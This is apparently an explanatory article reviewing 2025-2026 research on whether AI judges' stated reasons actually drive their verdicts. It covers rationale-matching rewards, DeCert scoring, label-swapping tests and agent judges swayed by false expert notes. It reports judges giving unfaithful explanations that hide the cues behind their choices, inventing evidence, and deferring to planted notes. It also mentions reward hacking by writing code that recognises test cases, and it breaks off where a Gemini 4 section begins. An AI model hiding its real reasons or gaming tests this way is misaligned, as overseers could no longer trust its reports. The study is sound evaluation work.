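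The researchers then used the larger judges to train a policy and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests and creative-writing tasks. The policy scored 62.0% on creative writing when trained with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% when trained with the other judge. On difficult requests, it scored 19.1% and 21.2%, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

DeepSeek-R1 also labeled faults in the judges' individual reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. This share rose to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it, which may be right. The drop under the combined reward has a simpler explanation, which is that the checklists contain criticisms, so a judge that offers only praise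 has little chance of matching them.

Later work by Chen and colleagues supports part of this picture. Their judge, which became more accurate on final choices but less accurate on individual criteria, also agreed less with human reasons after verdict-only training (27.4%, down from 30.2%). Their full method raised that agreement to 35.3%. When they left out the reference rubrics but kept the second model's checks, the judge's accuracy on individual criteria rose from 58.6% before training to 63.4%, but its agreement with human reasons fell to 28.8%. A judge can therefore get better at assessing individual criteria while raising fewer of the points that people raised.

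An outside test of the RationaleRM reward found no benefit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used it as a baseline on seven benchmarks:

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RationaleRM's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Policies trained with the first two Gemma judges also performed almost equally, but this comparison reflects differences in the judges' training data more than the reward. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had human comments, so the RationaleRM judge trained on a fifth as many examples as the verdict-only judge.

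EnGRICH makes up for the shortage by training a second model on those comments to write checklists for the other 48,000 examples. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), from about the same time as RationaleRM, also extends human comments to examples without them, but it scores a critique's overall similarity to a person's critique instead of matching separate points.

### R-Align: references written by a model

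Another response to the shortage is to have a language model write the reference explanations, as *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does with Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the reviewers' comments into one explanation. For datasets that record only the preferred answer, Gemini is told which one won and explains why.

| | RationaleRM | R-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Human criticisms, split into points | One explanation, written or merged by Gemini |
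| What the matching model reads | The two lists of reasons | The request, both answers and both explanations |
| Score for the reasons | Share of points matched, adjusted for order | 1 if the judge identifies the decisive reasons, otherwise 0 |

R-Align's matching model also lists the reasons it classed as decisive and records whether the judge mentioned them. An auditor can therefore see why an explanation failed, but the single yes-or-no result gives no credit for a partly correct explanation.

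Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a mismatched explanation "spurious correctness", a more accurate name than deceptive alignment. On HelpSteer3, GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the critiques used to train Agent-RRM, gave a mismatched explanation for 38% of its correct verdicts. RRM-32B, a model trained as a judge, did so for 59%, compared with 40% for the general model Qwen3-14B, although the two were almost equally accurate.

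That difference may matter in training. When each of these two judges supplied the reward, the measured reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways and used each version to train an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| (%) | Judge's accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average on eight tests |
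|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Verdict-only reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

With an 8-billion-parameter judge, R-Align again gave the best average policy score, although the policy scored lower on instruction following with the R-Align judge than with the verdict-only one (26.9% compared with 30.3%). Verdict-only training slightly reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so it isn't always harmful.

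Policies scored higher on average when the judge used to train them more often got both the verdict and the explanation right (correlation 0.92 to 0.96). Their average scores correlated much less with the judge's verdict accuracy alone (0.22 to 0.38). This result is promising, but it rests on about seven judges, six of them versions of two Qwen3 models.

The reference explanations are the weakest part of the method. When Gemini is given the winner in advance, it writes its explanation to fit that verdict. Its instructions are to cite tone or brevity if it finds no more important difference. Gemini also decides whether explanations match in the benchmark, and its own explanations had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%. That rate may be low partly because Gemini was judging its own explanations. People checked 53 of Gemini's matching decisions and mostly agreed (an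 F1 score of 0.90), but all 53 came from HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid explanations, but they consider this a minor problem in practice because strong models rarely depart from the reference explanations. However, strong models could agree because they have similar tendencies, not because only one explanation is right. *Judging the Justification* (2026), the next case, uses no reference explanations.

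### What a matching reason can establish

Agreement with human reasons is evidence of good judgement, especially when the people had to point to specific faults. But the human list may omit a valid reason. In another published example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5's objection is that this overlooks Douglas Hurd, who also served in Thatcher's cabinet and had the surname the user gave.

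The objection is reasonable, but nothing on the checklist matches it. One human reviewer had mentioned the name Douglas, but the model that made the checklist discarded the remark as extraneous. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other reasons covered the whole list. A judge that offered only the point about Douglas Hurd would have scored zero.

A rationale can also score high on rationale consistency while giving false reasons. The metric measures how many human points the judge recovers, so a rationale with three matches and two invented faults scores the same as one with three matches and two real faults missing from the human list.

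A match also does not show that the reason produced the verdict. RationaleRM's training prompt asks the judge to predict which answer "human expert annotators" will favour. A judge could learn what reviewers usually complain about, list those complaints, and choose the winner using some other cue. Putting the reasons before the verdict and multiplying the two scores makes training more likely to penalise this when the cue gives the wrong answer, but not when it gives the right one.

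An auditor could test o3's reasons in the advertising example by adding the product's name to answer A and cutting its slogans to fewer than 100 characters. If o3 still preferred B by the same margin, those two faults probably had little influence on its choice. Neither RationaleRM nor R-Align includes such a test, so their results show whether judges give the expected reasons but not whether those reasons are faithful.

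## DeCert: checking whether an explanation supports its verdict

A judge's reason can be valid even if no person thought of it. DeCert, which researchers at the University of Connecticut and NEC Labs America released in October 2026, therefore scores rationales without human reference reasons. *Judging the Justification* treats a rationale as an argument with three possible weaknesses: its claims may be false, it may ignore important differences between the answers, or its conclusions, taken together, may not support the verdict. The experiments use pairs of single answers, not agent trajectories.

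### Splitting an argument into claims

The judge writes in a fixed format. For each axis, such as correctness or clarity, it makes an observation about each answer, names a winner and explains why. The system turns these statements into a list of claims and records which claims depend on which others.

In one published example, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly says about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and concludes "about 5 minutes". A judge might argue:

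1. Answer B divides the speed of light by 3,600 to convert it to metres per hour.
2. The conversion is therefore wrong.
3. Answer A is therefore better on correctness.

A model gives each claim $j$ two scores from 0 to 1. The score $g_j$ measures whether its facts are right, and $\ell_j$ measures whether it follows from the claims it rests on. The claim's final score is the lowest product of the two anywhere in its chain:

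$$q_j = \min_{h \in \text{Anc}^+(j)} g_h\,\ell_h,$$

where $\text{Anc}^+(j)$ contains the claim itself and every claim beneath it. If answer B had never divided by 3,600, claim 1 might score 0.2. Claims 2 and 3 could then score no more than 0.2, because good logic can't rescue a false premise. Taking the minimum also avoids punishing long arguments. Ten linked claims that each score 0.95 still give 0.95, whereas multiplying them would give 0.60.

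Soundness takes the score $s_k$ of the weakest claim on each axis and combines the axes using their weights $\omega_k$, which add up to 1:

$$S_{\text{snd}} = \prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}.$$

If correctness has a weight of 0.4 and its weakest claim scores 0.2, soundness falls to 0.53 even if everything else is perfect. An axis with no claims scores 1, so a judge could get perfect soundness by writing almost nothing.

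Coverage guards against that. A model that sees the request and both answers, but not the rationale, lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. It gives each issue $t$ an importance $\rho_t$ from 1 to 3. Another prompt matches issues to claims, using each claim only once so that a vague remark can't count for several issues. The score is

$$S_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\sum_t \rho_t\,c_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}.$$

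Here $c_t$ is the credit for issue $t$. It equals the final score of the claim paired with that issue, multiplied by 1 for a full match or 0.5 for a partial one, or 0 if no claim matches. The system chooses the pairing that gives the highest total. Suppose answer B's wrong conversion has importance 3 and its needless switch to minutes has importance 1. A rationale that identifies only the conversion error, with a claim scoring 0.9, gets 2.7/4, or about 0.68.

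### How far the reasons guarantee the verdict

Decision support measures whether the verdict holds in the worst case that the rationale allows. On each axis, the verified conclusions place A's lead between $L_k$ and $U_k$, on a scale from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). If the rationale establishes nothing about an axis, the lead could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The minimum support $M$ takes the end of each range that is worst for the chosen answer and adds these up using the axis weights:

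$$M = \begin{cases} \sum_k \omega_k L_k & \text{if the verdict is A,}\\ -\sum_k \omega_k U_k & \text{if the verdict is B.} \end{cases}$$

The decision-support score is $S_{\text{dec}} = (1+M)/2$, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a rationale chooses answer A:

| Axis | Weight | A's lead, according to the rationale | Worst case for A | Weight × worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
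| Factuality | 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Instruction-following | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | Not mentioned | −1 | −0.20 |

The minimum support is 0.04, so A wins even if B is far more efficient. If instruction-following and efficiency swap weights, the minimum support becomes 0.30 − 0.04 − 0.30 = −0.04, and the same rationale no longer guarantees the verdict. The decision-support score falls only from 0.52 to 0.48, so an auditor should check whether the score is above 0.5.

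In the experiments, the judge could only name A, B or a tie on each axis, which correspond to 1, −1 and 0. Leads such as 0.6 would require a finer scale. The judge's instructions also let it omit an axis on which the answers don't differ, but the formula treats the omission as complete uncertainty, so a judge can lose points for doing what its instructions allow. If the judge in the example had called efficiency a tie, the minimum support would have been 0.24.

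The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores:

$$Q = (S_{\text{snd}}\,S_{\text{cov}}\,S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}.$$

A zero on any of them makes the total zero, whereas scores of 1, 1 and 0 would average 0.67.

### Two right verdicts, one better argument

Qwen3-8B wrote two rationales for the light-travel question and chose answer A in both. In one, it identified the conversion error. In the other, it called B's five-minute conclusion "factually correct" and chose A largely for its presentation.

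| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts the wrong result | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The bad rationale's perfect decision support is surprising because only verified conclusions should count, and its conclusion on correctness, the most heavily weighted axis, rests partly on a false claim. The researchers explain that the rationale's stated conclusions favour A, which suggests that the system credited conclusions it should have rejected.

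Verdict-only training would treat these rationales as equally good. DeCert uses them as a training pair, teaching the judge to prefer the better argument when the correct verdict is the same. To find such pairs, the team collected eight judgements of each comparison, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked them by

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + 0.5\,Q}{1.5},$$

where $O$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human preference and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a good argument can't make up for a wrong verdict.

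If only some of the eight verdicts are correct, the highest- and lowest-ranked judgements form a pair. If all eight are correct, the best and worst rationales form a pair, provided their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. The team discards comparisons for which all eight verdicts are wrong.

This produced about 8,000 pairs from about 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons. In roughly 3,000 of the pairs, both sides had the same correct verdict. Two 8-billion-parameter models were first trained to imitate the highest-ranked judgements, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

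### Better verdicts and less position bias

The researchers also trained both models on data from the same source, selected only by whether the verdict was correct. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts here only if the judge is right in both answer orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 |
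| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 |

Each JudgeBench gain is 12 or 13 of 350 pairs, which could be chance, although that is less likely because both models improved. DeCert's scores may also favour GPT-4o's judgements over Qwen's, in which case some of the improvement would come from imitating a stronger model.

The same-verdict pairs seem to matter, since adding them to verdict-only training raised Llama's accuracy in both orders on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. Selecting the data by the ordinary average of the three scores gave an accuracy of only 43.0%, which is worse than verdict-only training. The average may have selected poor examples, because a rationale with one serious flaw can still rank highly. Changing the minimum quality gap from 0.25 to 0.15 or 0.20 made little difference.

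Training also made the judges less sensitive to which answer came first:

| HelpSteer3 (%) | Llama, before | Llama, DeCert | Qwen, before | Qwen, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original order | 63.9 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Same choice in both orders | 61.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Right in both orders | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 62.9 |

The training data contained no deliberately swapped pairs. For Qwen, imitation alone raised accuracy in both orders to only 53.8%, so nearly all of that gain came from the preference pairs. But this table compares DeCert with untrained models, so verdict-only training might have produced part of the improvement.

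The rationales improved as well. On Wang and colleagues' measure comparing a judge's reasons with people's, the score rose from 0.206 before training to 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 with them. DeCert didn't use the human reasons, so the higher score is useful independent evidence of improvement. The share of reasons that didn't support their conclusion fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported assertions that an answer was correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1% but remained common.

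The researchers did not use the judge to train a policy. Lai and colleagues trained policies with their own judges, and the judges that gave better explanations produced better policies. It is not known whether DeCert has the same benefit.

### When models check the checker

DeCert replaces reference explanations with the judgement of other models, which can also be wrong. The researchers compared only the issue finder with human annotations. On 500 examples, GPT-4o-mini, the model they chose, found on average 29% of the issues in the human annotations, and only 32% of the issues it listed were in those annotations. They point out that the larger GPT-4o found hardly any more, but this means both models missed about 70%. The human lists may be incomplete, but a judge can still get a lower coverage score for omitting something that people didn't consider important.

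To test the scores, the team planted flaws in 2,000 judgements. They counted a flaw as detected if the score fell by more than 0.05.

| Flaws detected (%) | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

Each score mostly detects the kind of flaw it targets, which supports using all three. But the overall score also fell in 16.5% of cases when the team added a true advantage of the losing answer, and in 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details. An auditor would have a harder task than this test suggests, because they would have no unedited version to compare with. Made-up details planted for a test may also be easier to spot than a judge's own mistakes.

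Evidence from other tasks suggests that splitting text into claims is the more reliable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses and found only one that misstated the original.

Checking claims is much harder. *Peerify* (2026) had models verify claims from peer reviews, and the strongest model reached only 44% and 54% accuracy on two difficult sets. In a sample of 150 errors from an easier set, just over half happened because the model was too strict, such as when it rejected a claim because the paper didn't repeat an exact count.

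Models can also be too lenient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three models to rate explanations of why a request was denied. When asked whether the reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5, and the ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When GPT-6 Luna was asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, its ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). A checker may therefore need a specific, testable question.

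Expert labels offer another way to make a checker more reliable. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model judging mathematical proofs could earn full reward for the right score even if it invented the errors it reported. They had mathematicians rate the judge's analyses, then trained a second model on those ratings to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. Adding the second model's assessment to the judge's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. But the second model also measured this improvement, so the judge may partly have learned to write analyses that this model rates highly.

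DeCert's evidence checker has no comparable human validation. The human-labeled critiques from Pisupati and colleagues could help validate it on agent trajectories, but such labels take a long time to produce. Their reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service trajectory and 30 on each coding trajectory.

### Consistent but wrong

A rationale can fully support a wrong verdict. The benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of single answers in seven languages. For a sample in English, Norwegian and Urdu, the researchers read the judges' rationales without seeing the questions or answers and tried to work out which verdict each supported.

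Readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales when it was wrong and from 85% when it was right. When the verdict was wrong, they recovered the right one from only 2% of the rationales, and in most of the remaining cases they couldn't tell which verdict the rationale supported. A rationale's consistency with its verdict was therefore almost useless for judging whether the verdict was correct.

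Many rationales include the verdict itself, which makes it easy to recover. To test whether the reasons also supported the verdict, Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence with wording such as "better" or "equally" and had a language model infer the verdict from the rest. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the model's inference still matched the judge's choice 59% of the time and matched the human choice 23% of the time.

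"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one person's label, and those labels are sometimes debatable. In one comparison, a user wants unique selling points for an online survey tool. The human reviewer preferred answer A because it was more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because A listed general benefits of online software instead of features that set the product apart. Gemini's reason may well be better.

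These results matter for DeCert because its decision-support score measures a form of consistency. During training, human preferences show which verdicts are correct, but an auditor usually has no such label. The auditor then has to rely on soundness and coverage to detect a wrong verdict, and the models used to assess them may make the same mistake. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%.

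### Do the reasons follow the evidence?

DeCert also tested how rationales change when the answers do. It made a small edit to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. In the light-travel example, such an edit might correct answer B's conversion.

| Response to the edit (%) | Llama, before | Llama, DeCert | Qwen, before | Qwen, DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates its assessment of the issue | 64.5 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 93.4 |
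| Repeats a claim that is no longer true | 34.0 | 11.1 | 30.5 | 7.3 |

The trained judges were much less likely to repeat stock criticisms regardless of the answer's content. But a judge could describe every edit accurately and still choose the longer answer each time. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't show whether the rationales are faithful. One way to test this is to change something that should not affect the verdict, such as an irrelevant label, and check whether the verdict changes and, if it does, whether the rationale mentions the change.

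## The label-swapping experiment: explanations that follow irrelevant cues

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) tests judges with labels that should not matter. Each judge compares the same two summaries of a document several times, and only the information about who wrote them changes. The experiment does not test agent trajectories.

### Changing the label and nothing else

| Condition | What the judge sees |
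|---|---|
| No labels | The two summaries |
| True labels | Summary 1 labeled as an LLM's work, summary 2 as the work of an older program that copies sentences from the document |
| Swapped labels | The same labels the other way round |
| Badge | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Late correction | Swapped labels, then the true ones once the judge has answered |

The texts stay the same word for word, and the judges run without random sampling, so any change in the output must come from the label.

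The researchers measure two effects. The first is how much more often the judge chooses a summary when it carries a particular label. If a judge chooses each summary about half the time without labels, but chooses summary 1 in 80% of comparisons when it carries the "LLM" label, the effect is about 30 percentage points.

The labels can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. A judge might choose summary 2 both times, but praise it for including a key date when the summaries are unlabeled and for its "natural, human tone" when they are labeled.

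The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all now old, and each made 1,000 comparisons per condition. They nearly always preferred a real LLM summary to one from an older program, so a label could make little difference. For most tests, the team therefore had the same LLM write both summaries as paraphrases, which makes the "true" label false for one summary in each pair. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

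### What the labels did to the verdicts

The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 when the instructions simply asked which summary was better.

| Summary 1 chosen (%) | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
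| Zephyr 7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts. Even the meaningless badge moved four judges toward summary 1 and Qwen toward summary 2.

The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. All five judges chose summary 1 more often than they did without labels, even though it now carried the older program's label. If they had been following the labels, they should have chosen it less often. Either the presence of any label pushed them toward the first summary, or the team counted choices by label instead of by text. The article's breakdown reports a shift of 21 to 25 points toward summary 2 for every judge, which doesn't match most of the counts under either explanation.

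The late corrections suggest that the judges respond to the content of the labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after receiving the true labels, although being told that a label was wrong may itself prompt a change.

An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented details, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, to pairs of answers. They then swapped the details within each pair and counted how often the judge's explanations mentioned them. On 100 pairs of creative-writing samples, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text by 71 percentage points. On factual answers, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate by 30 points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the dates.

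Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the dates 57% of the time for factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. For creative writing, they mentioned the dates only 5% of the time, and its choices shifted by 29 points. The dates may have come up more often for factual answers because a date could be a legitimate reason to doubt one.

Counting mentions of a label is an imperfect test, because a judge may mention the label only to dismiss it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this point about hints in models' reasoning, so it counts only statements that the hint influenced the answer.

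In both label experiments, the output format puts the choice before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the choice and can at best accurately describe what produced it.

### Measuring a change in the explanation

*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares explanations by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change between explanations $x$ and $y$ is

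$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2},$$

where $\cos(x,y)$ is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average change was 0.75 to 0.81 for judges that kept the same verdict, which the researchers interpret as substantial rewriting.

These numbers are hard to believe. A change of 0.78 requires a cosine of −0.56, so the two embeddings would point in largely opposite directions. Yet the same model was explaining the same choice between the same texts. In a separate test that padded one summary with repetition, the average change for the same judges and instructions was only 0.14 to 0.18. The team may have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

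Even a correct calculation of how much an explanation's wording changed would not show whether its reasons changed. "Summary 1 covers all three causes" and "Summary 1 covers only two of the three causes" are worded similarly but contradict each other, and a judge could reword its whole explanation without changing any of its reasons. A better measure would list the claims in each explanation and record which ones appeared, disappeared or reversed.

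The measure also needs a control, since any small edit to a prompt can change a model's wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests judges that look for the faulty step in an agent's log, paraphrases the step whose wording may reveal the answer and, as a control, separately paraphrases a different step. If only the first edit lowers accuracy, the judge was probably relying on that wording.

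*Faithful or Fabricated?* also measures whether each explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the label-favoured source or of the other one. Scores range from 0, when no explanation is closer to the favoured source, to 1, when every explanation is. Mistral had the highest average, about 0.43, so even its explanations were closer to the other source slightly more often. Without the same score for unlabeled summaries, these results can't show that the labels shaped the explanations.

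### Set criteria and locked notes

The team tried two remedies. In the first, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, they had the judge write notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages. The judge could not edit these notes afterwards and was told to base its scores and verdict only on them.

| Range across the five judges (%) | Simple instructions | Set criteria | Locked notes |
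|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, no labels | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Ties, true labels | 0 | 8–22 | 83–93 |
| Summary 1 chosen, no labels | 46–55 | 10–21 | 3–9 |
| Summary 1 chosen, true labels | 75–100 | 66–92 | 4–9 |
| Verdict changed after late correction | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |

With set criteria, the judges recognised most of the ties until the labels appeared, then usually chose the summary labelled as an LLM's. The shift toward summary 1 was larger than with simple instructions, so the researchers conclude that criteria made judges more susceptible to labels. But a judge that starts with many ties has more verdicts that can shift. With true labels, four of the five judges chose summary 1 less often under set criteria than under simple instructions.

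Criteria also did little to stop style from influencing the judges. When the team padded one summary or made its tone more confident, judges using criteria moved 8 to 14 points toward that summary, compared with 4 to 11 points for judges given simple instructions.

Locked notes almost eliminated the effect of labels and limited the shift caused by style changes to 2 points. The many ties also match the human check. A developer who knows about an irrelevant label can delete it, so notes are more useful against cues that are hard to remove, such as length or tone.

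Labels can still influence the notes despite the lock, because the published instructions show the judge the labels as it writes. The summaries also remain visible during scoring, and the only safeguard is an instruction to ignore them. Passing only the notes to a separate scoring model would enforce that instruction.

The researchers did not measure the extra time or computation required. They also did not report whether judges with locked notes still recognise a real difference in quality, which matters for training because the policy cannot learn from a tie.

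Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, show that telling a model to ignore citations can make it miss real differences in quality. In each of their test pairs, both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the one with citation-style formatting omits a necessary piece of evidence. Both human reviewers preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 always chose it under ordinary instructions, but only 2% of the time under the strictest instructions to ignore citations, when it called nearly all the other pairs ties. The strictest instructions were a deliberate stress test, but even under milder ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time.

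A two-step procedure brought all three commercial judges back to 97% or more. The first model call converts each answer into a record of its conclusion, evidence and omissions, without the citation formatting. The second call compares the records. The procedure used about four times as many tokens and cost five to six times as much. Because the first call identifies missing evidence, it does part of the judging.

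### False notes about an agent's work

Agent judges can check facts for themselves, which should make irrelevant cues less influential. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four judges that could read an agent's full trajectory, run code and inspect the resulting files or database. Before some runs, the researchers added a note saying that an expert had reviewed the trajectory and reached a confident verdict. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it.

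This note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When a note said the agent had failed, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

The judge followed the note despite having better evidence, although an expert's opinion has some relevance and the judge had no way to detect that the note was false. A weaker hint, from someone who admitted to only skimming the trajectory, overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

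The team had another model compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and classify what went wrong:

- **Overtrust:** the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invents evidence for the note's verdict.
- **Under-investigation:** the judge stops at the first sign that the note is right.

Overtrust accounted for 67% of the overturned verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the two open-weight judges' failures were spread across all three types. The difference matters to auditors because they can spot overtrust by reading the judge's reasoning, which contains the correct conclusion, but can detect invented evidence only by comparing the reasoning with the trajectory.

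The Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict in runs where they investigated for longer. Task difficulty, rather than the investigation itself, could explain this, because harder tasks may need more steps and also leave more room for doubt. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but didn't eliminate them, and they also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

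### Why a stable judge may still be unfaithful

If an irrelevant label changes a judge's output, something besides the evidence shaped that output. A judge that ignores every label in these experiments may still rely on other irrelevant cues. For example, it could always prefer the longer answer while writing explanations about accuracy.

A judge's verdicts can also be stable because they depend little on the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 medical conversations, each with one criterion and two answers, one written to meet it and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. A small model wrote the answers, so some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but that is unlikely to explain all the failures.

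*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests reward models as suggested earlier for o3's reasons, by changing what a reason describes and scoring the answer again. If the stated reason for preferring an answer is that it gave a concrete example, the method removes the example and adds one to the other answer. The explanation passes the stricter version of the test if the first answer's score falls and the second's rises. Passing shows that the reward model responds to examples, but a judge could respond to them without using the explanation it wrote.

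### Changing the reasons themselves

A more direct test would be to edit, remove or replace a judge's own rationale and measure the effect on its score. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for agent trajectories, though several have tried something similar with other material.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give a verdict without writing an explanation first. On difficult comparisons of answers, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed about the same or improved slightly. Written reasoning therefore seems to affect some judges' verdicts more than others'. But the test removes the whole explanation, so it can't show whether any particular reason mattered.

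The most informative numbers come from *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), in which seven judges vote, see one another's verdicts and reasons, and vote again. The second vote is unanimous much more often. The researchers repeated it with different information:

| What judges received before the second vote | Share of the full rise in unanimity (%) |
|---|---|
| The other judges' verdicts and reasons | 100 |
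| The other judges' verdicts only | 91.5 |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 79.6 |

Adding reasons to the verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have appeared without any arguments, though a developer who read the discussion could easily think the judges had persuaded one another. But the reasons came from other judges, so the result doesn't show how much a judge relies on its own.

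In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), language models rated an answer as more plausible when they were first given an argument for it, and less plausible when given one against it. A judge's own rationale could have a similar effect if the judge writes it before the score.

Researchers have more experience testing the reasoning of ordinary models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning short at many points, forces an answer each time, and measures how much the answer's probability differs from its probability with the full reasoning. An average difference of zero means the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

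Cutting text also removes information, as *CRoS* (2026) points out, so a large effect doesn't prove that the model was following the argument. The measure is also easy to exploit. When researchers used it as a training reward, the reasoning averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an ordinary reward for correct answers, and a smaller share of its steps was informative.

Replacing a reason, as in the edit suggested earlier for Agent-RRM's analysis of the Tunguska attempt, partly avoids this problem. An auditor should also rerun the judge on the unedited version, because some judges change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10% of its verdicts on identical inputs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no more than 0.24%.

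If the edit raises the score well beyond this normal variation, the edited sentence influenced the score. If it doesn't, the rationale may not have affected the score, or the judge may have reread the trajectory and detected that the edited sentence was false. Hiding the trajectory during scoring would rule out the second explanation but also change the judge under test, so an auditor could draw firm conclusions only about a judge that already scores from its notes alone.

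## Gemini 4 and other models: what developers record and disclose about rewards

An auditor can edit a judge's rationale and rerun the judge only if the developer kept the judge, the trajectory and the original output. A mistake at Google suggests what else is worth keeping. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. An example of reward hacking is writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

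### A penalty on the wrong text

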